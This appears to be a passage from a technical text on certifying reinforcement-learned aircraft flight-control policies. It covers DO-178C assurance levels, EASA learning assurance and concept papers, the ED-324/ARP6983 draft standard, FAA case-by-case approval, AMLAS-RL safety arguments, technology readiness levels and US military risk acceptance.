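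## Certification rules and readiness levels

As of early December 2026, none of the main American and European certification documents offers an established way to approve a frozen policy, trained by reinforcement learning, to move a passenger aeroplane's elevator, ailerons and rudder when no other controller can take over. A failure of such a policy would be catastrophic. The industry standard nearest to publication leaves out both reinforcement learning and functions this critical, and the European guidance that covers reinforcement learning is still a proposal.

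Regulators are more willing to approve learned software that only advises a pilot. Armed forces can fly aircraft that a civil regulator would reject, because their own officials are authorized to accept the risk.

### Development assurance levels

A bearing wears out at a rate that engineers can measure on a test rig. A software error sits in the program from the start and causes a failure whenever the right inputs arrive, and no affordable test can show that this happens less than once in a billion hours. Civil aviation therefore regulates how carefully developers build and check software. A safety assessment works out the worst effect that a function's failure could have, and this sets the function's *development assurance level* (DAL). DO-178C, the software standard that the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept, sets out the work required at each level:

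| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, in both directions |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

If a program sounds an alarm when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, the level A tests must show that changing either the height or the wheel position alone can change whether the alarm sounds.

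A DAL describes the rigour of the development work and, according to DO-178C, doesn't imply any particular failure rate. A developer who meets all 71 objectives has done what regulators ask for when a function's failure could be catastrophic, but has not measured whether the software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours.

A system's design can lower the level that one of its parts needs. Under ARP4754, the companion standard for aircraft systems, a developer can divide a function whose failure would be catastrophic between independent parts and build one to level A and another to level C, provided no single failure is catastrophic. For the passenger aeroplane, this would mean adding runtime assurance, with the monitor and backup at level A and the policy at level C.

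The developer has to justify that reduction. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA gives no credit merely because a learned component is a small part of a larger system. A monitor that shares the policy's GPS receiver, for example, isn't independent of the policy.

### Why DO-178C fits learned weights badly

Under DO-178C, a developer starts with a requirement, such as "never add more than 2 newtons of thrust", divides it into detailed requirements, then writes and tests code for each. A reviewer can trace any line of code back to the requirement it implements, and a line without one must be justified or removed. Tracing in both directions between requirements and code is one of the main protections against unintended behaviour.

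Nobody can trace a trained network this way. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, gives two reasons: people can't directly understand the design of a complex model, and its low-level design doesn't trace directly to the functions the aircraft needs. RAPTOR, the policy that flew ten different drones, has 2,084 parameters, and no requirement explains why a given parameter has its value.

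Code coverage also becomes almost meaningless. The three-neuron network from the previous section adds thrust of $y=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$ newtons when the drone is $x$ metres too low. If training had produced a 3 in place of the 1, the source code would be identical, because the program reads that number from a file of weights. A test at $x=0.5$ runs every line in either version and returns 0.5 newtons. But at $x=3$, the original version adds 1 newton and the other adds 3, exceeding the 2-newton limit. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can give a neural network 100 per cent coverage, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

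DO-178C still applies to the program that runs the network. It can help show that the program computes the function that training produced, stays within its memory limit and finishes on time, but not that the function is safe.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's approach is *learning assurance*, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. In the definition Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, it covers the planned and systematic work needed to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to inputs absent from training and withstand disturbances.

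The developer first declares an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. For the altitude-holding drone, this could be heights of 10 to 120 metres, gusts of up to 8 metres per second, four working motors and position errors of at most 2 metres. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) derives such a domain for a collision-avoidance system from a description of its intended operation, the conditions around the whole system and a breakdown of its functions.

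The declared domain partly replaces the missing trace from requirement to code. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest guidance, calls it a "proxy" for traceability. Although engineers can't trace a command to the requirement that produced it, they can check whether the aircraft was inside the declared limits when the network issued the command.

Traditional development follows a V, with requirements going down one side and verification up the other. Learning assurance adds another V for data and training, which makes a W. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), from a joint project with a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, sets out the stages, which run roughly as follows:

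1. Engineers turn the aircraft's requirements into requirements for the learned component.
2. They collect and prepare the data, with separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose the network, the training algorithm and the measures of performance.
4. They train the model.
5. They check the trained model on data kept out of training.
6. They convert the model into a form that the aircraft's computer can run.
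7. They verify the converted model on that computer and integrate it.
8. They review the data and training independently, then check the component and the larger system against their requirements.

The sequence suits a network that finds runways in photographs, because each photograph has a right answer and retraining the network doesn't change the photographs. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning produces most of its own data, so every update changes which states it visits. The data also contain rewards instead of correct commands.

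For such a policy, "representative data" has to mean an accurate simulator and a suitable spread of episodes. The review would also need to cover the reward, which the list above omits. In the Turkish Aerospace upset-recovery policy, the danger of negative g came from the reward, and even a perfect data set wouldn't have revealed it.

### Evidence of generalisation and robustness

EASA's concept paper asks for quantifiable *generalisation bounds*, which limit how much worse a model may do in use than in testing. A standard one, from Hoeffding's inequality, holds with 95 per cent confidence:

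$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of $n$ independent test flights that failed, and $p$ is the true failure rate. With 10,000 flights, the square-root term is about 0.012, so if 1 per cent failed, the true rate is at most 2.2 per cent. If none failed, the rule of three gives a tighter upper bound of 0.03 per cent, which is still far above a limit of one failure in a billion hours.

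Each test flight of a controller counts as one sample because the steps within a flight depend on each other. A million steps from 1,000 flights therefore count as 1,000 samples. Like the rule of three, the bound assumes that the test flights resemble those in service. A developer can satisfy a request for a "quantifiable" bound with one that is far above the target rate for catastrophic failures.

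The requirement for robustness is harder to meet because it covers corner cases across the whole operational design domain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives this as the reason statistical testing alone is insufficient. For example, the re-entry controllers described earlier trained with eight varying parameters. Dividing each into only five ranges gives 390,625 combinations, and a set of 100 tests reaches at most 100 of them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA and the standards groups are exploring formal proofs and runtime monitors as further evidence.

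Tests outside the original training conditions can show where an agent needs more training. Senczyszyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, describes a learned agent that had to keep a minimum separation from obstacles. It succeeded in 100 per cent of tests in the baseline condition, 90 per cent with a new type of obstacle and 55 per cent in heavy wind. After the team added wind to the training, the success rate in heavy wind rose to 95 per cent.

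The 95 per cent is a good result for retraining, but it doesn't measure performance in an unseen condition, because the team had already trained the agent on wind. The same procedure would need another disturbance, kept out of training, to show whether the agent had become more robust in general. A controller that violates its minimum separation once in 20 attempts is also far from ready for a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

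Declaring an operating domain limits the safety claim to certain conditions and makes someone responsible for keeping the aircraft within them, but it does not make the policy work outside them. If the gust limit is 8 metres per second, an operator can cancel a flight when the forecast is for 12. An enemy who knows the limit will try to create conditions that exceed it, or will look inside the domain for the few states in which the policy fails.

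### Where the rules stand

SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards organisations, are jointly writing a standard for learning assurance, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. EASA has published a formal Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) and concept papers that set out what it expects before binding rules exist. The FAA has a roadmap and approves projects individually. The table applies these documents to the passenger aeroplane's policy.

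| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Position of a reinforcement-learned policy at level A |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft | Outside the scope on both counts |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Outside what EASA would initially accept, on both counts |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed, replies pending | General requirements for AI that assists or cooperates with people, with no rules yet for particular uses |
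| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Proposed June 2026 | Technique within the scope, but no approval route in force |
| FAA roadmap | Version I, 2024 | No detailed rule, and a policy of starting with less critical functions |

### ED-324/ARP6983

The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in models that don't change during operation, up to level C. Developers can't use it if their safety assessment gives a higher level. SAE International and EUROCAE say they set these limits to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, and they planned to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue.

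In August 2025 they were aiming to publish the first issue in June 2026. An SAE ballot had just produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible working group's page, lists the standard as still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group also plans a report on reinforcement learning for 30 June 2027. That report will analyse what the standard lacks, as a step towards a second issue, but it won't be a standard that manufacturers can follow.

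A developer might try to get round the exclusion by training a teacher through reinforcement learning and then, much as the RAPTOR team did, training another network to copy the teacher's commands. The copy learns from labelled examples, so its training could be described as supervised learning. But learning assurance also requires correct labels, and here the labels are the teacher's commands, so the developer would still have to justify the commands of a policy trained on rewards.

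The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, which the working group is examining separately. This division is awkward for a flight controller. False position data brought the simulated delivery drones too close to each other, and the policy would have responded the same way whether the data came from an attacker or a faulty receiver. A manufacturer that assigns the problem to its security team alone may never test how the policy responds.

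SAE and EUROCAE also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is reasonable for a network that estimates a distance, if engineers know how large an error the aircraft can tolerate. It is less convincing for a policy that commands the aircraft hundreds of times a second, because small errors that are each within the threshold can accumulate and cause a crash.

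### EASA's concept papers and proposed rules

EASA describes Issue 02 of its concept paper as a first set of usable objectives and not yet as definitive guidance, but it can apply the objectives to individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would initially accept only components that are trained offline by supervised learning and contain no items at level A or B.

EASA also classifies AI by how much it leaves to people, separately from how serious a failure would be. At Level 1, the AI assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can act under human oversight. At Level 3, called advanced automation, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A system that suggests a radio frequency and one that estimates landing speed could both be Level 1, yet an error in the landing speed could do far more harm. The passenger aeroplane's policy would probably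 be Level 3, since nobody could take over from it.

EASA published its formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will apply these general requirements to particular parts of aviation. Until then, developers can't tell exactly how the requirements will apply to a flight controller.

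Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) published as a proposal and opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, it allows a Level 3 system to be overseen either by a remote person, who can step in when the system raises an alert, or by an independent system.

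The X-15 accident is a good reason to be careful with both, since Michael Adams had no alert that he needed to step in. EASA notes more generally in its conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". An independent system can react faster than a person, but it is subject to the limits of monitors described in the previous section.

The essay also describes a proposal called *net safety benefit*. Certification has traditionally considered the harm a system might do if it failed and given no credit for accidents it might prevent. Under the proposal, a dedicated EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one step for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer. The pilots saved by the F-16's ground-avoidance system show why the idea is attractive. But the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, so the passenger aeroplane's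 policy would stay at level A however many accidents its maker expected it to prevent.

Another proposal would let developers gather experience through *shadow operations*, for example by having the policy compute commands during ordinary flights while a pilot or conventional autopilot controls the aircraft. A fleet could collect far more hours this way than a test programme could, at little risk, and the recordings would include real sensor faults and weather.

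For a controller, though, data from shadow operations have the same weakness as the recordings used in behaviour cloning, because the aircraft never enters the states that the policy's errors would have led to. Shadow operations can reveal where the policy's commands differ from the pilot's and which conditions were missing from training, but they can't measure how often the policy would crash.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

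The FAA wants developers to use existing aviation requirements except where these prove inadequate. It plans to introduce AI in small steps, beginning with frozen policies in low-risk uses. Under its roadmap, the designer is responsible for what a system does, including any task it takes over from the pilot. The FAA avoids calling AI a copilot because that could obscure who is accountable.

The roadmap cites the collision-avoidance system ACAS X as an example of machine learning already used in aviation standards. ACAS X is an encouraging precedent for optimised behaviour but a limited one for neural networks, because engineers can inspect any entry in its lookup table and a pilot usually carries out its advice.

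When existing methods don't fit a project, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence for it in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an issue paper for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The company submitted the network's design, its operational design domain, the origin of the training data, the training procedure and test results, and the FAA agreed to a way of showing compliance.

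This is an advance because it gives developers an accepted method for using a neural network in an aircraft. But the function is at level D, and a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. Extending the method to the passenger aeroplane's policy would mean moving up three levels, giving the network direct control instead of an advisory role, and training it with rewards instead of supervised examples.

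The FAA and EASA also disagree about where to look for evidence. EASA began with general objectives for the development process. The FAA worries that ED-324 concentrates too much on that process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to state requirements for six characteristics of the model and then show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
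- what it does inside and outside its operational design domain
- the statistical error to expect in use
- how much confidence the evidence gives in its outputs
- how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The FAA has a good argument, because two teams can follow the same process and get different policies. But a regulator needs evidence about both the process and the finished model, since tests can't show that catastrophic failures are as rare as required, and a good process may prevent errors that the tests would miss.

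The FAA's list also fits supervised learning better than reinforcement learning. It includes a measure of how closely an output matches the expected one. For a policy that recovers an aeroplane from a spin, several sequences of commands may work, and there is no table of correct ones to compare against. The applicant would have to replace that measure with one for whole flights, such as the height lost during recovery.

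### AMLAS-RL and structured safety arguments

A developer without an applicable standard can still set out the case for safety in a form that others can check. In an *assurance argument*, the developer breaks a safety claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each one. AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, applies this approach to machine learning in six stages, which cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

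*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components (2025)* adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. It builds the safety argument iteratively, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. Iteration is useful here because developers who find a failure during verification may have to revise the reward or the simulator.

An argument of this kind for the altitude-holding drone might start from the claim that the drone won't hit the ground within its declared domain. Four smaller claims could support it:

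| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The simulator is accurate in gusts of up to 8 m/s | Differences between predicted and measured motion in real flights |
| Training covered the declared domain | A record of how often each combination of conditions occurred |
| The frozen policy keeps a safe height | 3,000 randomly drawn simulated flights without a failure |
| The drone lands if conditions exceed the domain | Flight tests of the gust detector and the landing controller |

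Laying the argument out this way helps a reviewer find a weak step and object to it, instead of having to accept or reject a general assurance that the drone is safe. For example, the 3,000 flights support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent per flight only if the simulator is accurate, and its accuracy depends on flights that an earlier policy may have flown along different paths.

However, a tidy safety case can make it hard to see how little evidence supports it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had missed serious dangers and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A developer who has watched a policy complete thousands of simulated flights could easily make the same assumption about the policy.

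Another difference is that the wheeled vehicle can often stop when its software detects a problem, while a passenger aeroplane in flight cannot. Anyone arguing that the aeroplane is safe has to explain how it will reach a runway after the policy has failed, and that may be harder to support than any claim about the training.

### What a readiness level records

*Technology readiness levels* (TRLs) measure how far a technology has come from an idea to a working system. NASA developed the scale to plan space projects. *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) proposes a version with stages suited to data and trained models.

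| Level | NASA's scale | Scale for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | First principles |
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Research towards a goal |
| 2 | Concept formulated | Proof of principle |
| 3 | Concept shown to work in analysis or experiment | System development |
| 4 | Component tested in a laboratory | Proof of concept |
| 5 | Component tested in a relevant environment | Working capability |
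| 6 | Prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | Application development |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in its operational environment | Integration |
| 8 | Finished system qualified by testing | Ready for its mission |
| 9 | System proven in operation | Deployment |

Suppose the maker of the passenger aeroplane installs its policy in an experimental aircraft. The aircraft makes 400 half-hour flights on ordinary routes, in gusts of up to 8 metres per second, and the safety pilots never have to take over. An assessor could fairly give the policy level 7 on NASA's scale, because a prototype has worked in its intended environment. The policy would also be at about level 7 on the machine-learning scale, because the team has integrated it with a real aircraft.

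Those flights add up to 200 hours without a failure, which by the rule of three supports a failure rate below 1.5 per cent per hour, or one failure in 67 hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure is 15 million times lower. A policy that fails once in every 500 hours would complete all 200 hours without a failure about two times in three, so it would probably earn the same level 7 as a policy that fails once in a million hours.

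Even if the policy reached level 9 with 2,000 faultless hours in service, it could still have a failure rate of one in 667 hours. NASA's scale is meant to help managers decide whether a technology is mature enough to build into a larger project, not to measure failure rates. The 200 hours in a real aircraft are very good evidence of that maturity, because they show that the policy is more than a simulation exercise.

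A readiness level also applies only to a particular environment. If the airline wants to fly the same aeroplane into mountain airports with gusts of 12 metres per second, the 400 flights no longer count as a demonstration in the operational environment. An assessor might give the policy level 7 for the original routes and only level 5 for the mountain airports, a difference that a press release quoting a single level would leave out.

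Retraining raises a further problem, because NASA's scale rates a technology and a policy with new weights looks like the same technology. A team could retrain a level 7 policy and keep the rating, although the new version has never flown. Lavin and colleagues' scale handles this better because it includes reviews between levels and planned returns to earlier ones, such as from deployment back to proof of concept when a team develops an improved version. If the scale were applied strictly, the team would have to repeat part of the work before claiming the old level again.

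### How military approval differs

Each US military service approves its own aircraft, which don't need a civil type certificate. The services use criteria from a Defense Department handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C. Engineers select the criteria that apply to an aircraft, agree on how to check each one and report any the aircraft can't meet. The service can then approve flight with restrictions, such as a minimum height or a reserved area of airspace.

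Military practice differs most from civil practice in allowing an official to accept a risk that engineers have failed to remove. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, rates each risk as low, medium, serious or high by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. Accepting a serious risk requires a more senior acquisition official, and accepting a high risk requires the service's head of acquisition.

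The previous section estimated that a learned policy with a ground-avoidance monitor might hit the ground about twice in a million hours. Over a fighter's life of 8,000 hours, the probability of such a crash is about 1.5 per cent. A catastrophic accident with that probability is a high risk on the standard's example scale. A civil regulator would reject the design if it applied the limit for large passenger aircraft, but a military service could fly it if the responsible official decided the benefit was worth the danger.

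Accepting the risk can be sensible. Fighter pilots already accept dangers that airline passengers don't, and an uncrewed aircraft may have nobody on board. But the official needs a reasonable estimate of the risk to know what they are accepting. For a learned policy facing an unfamiliar opponent, the estimated probability may be little more than a guess, even though someone must still choose a category in the risk matrix.

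A safety pilot makes a test much easier to approve because the hazard is then a failure from which the pilot can't recover, which should be much rarer than a failure of the policy. With safety pilots aboard, agents could fly the X-62A while their developers were still changing them. Such an approval covers only the test, with its pilot, height limits and reserved airspace. If the service removes the pilot, it needs a new assessment, because the pilot was one of the main reasons the test was acceptable.

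A policy that chooses targets and fires on them also comes under the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An agent that only flies the aircraft, or tells a pilot when to fire, doesn't meet that definition. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must review it before formal development and again before it enters service.

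The directive also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures, and retesting if machine learning changes how a weapon operates. Both requirements address weaknesses that turned up in the simulated contests. The directive doesn't specify how hard the test adversary must search for a weakness or how often the weapon may fail, so a service could run a few exercises against its own pilots and consider the requirement met. Training a new opponent against the frozen policy would be a much stricter test.
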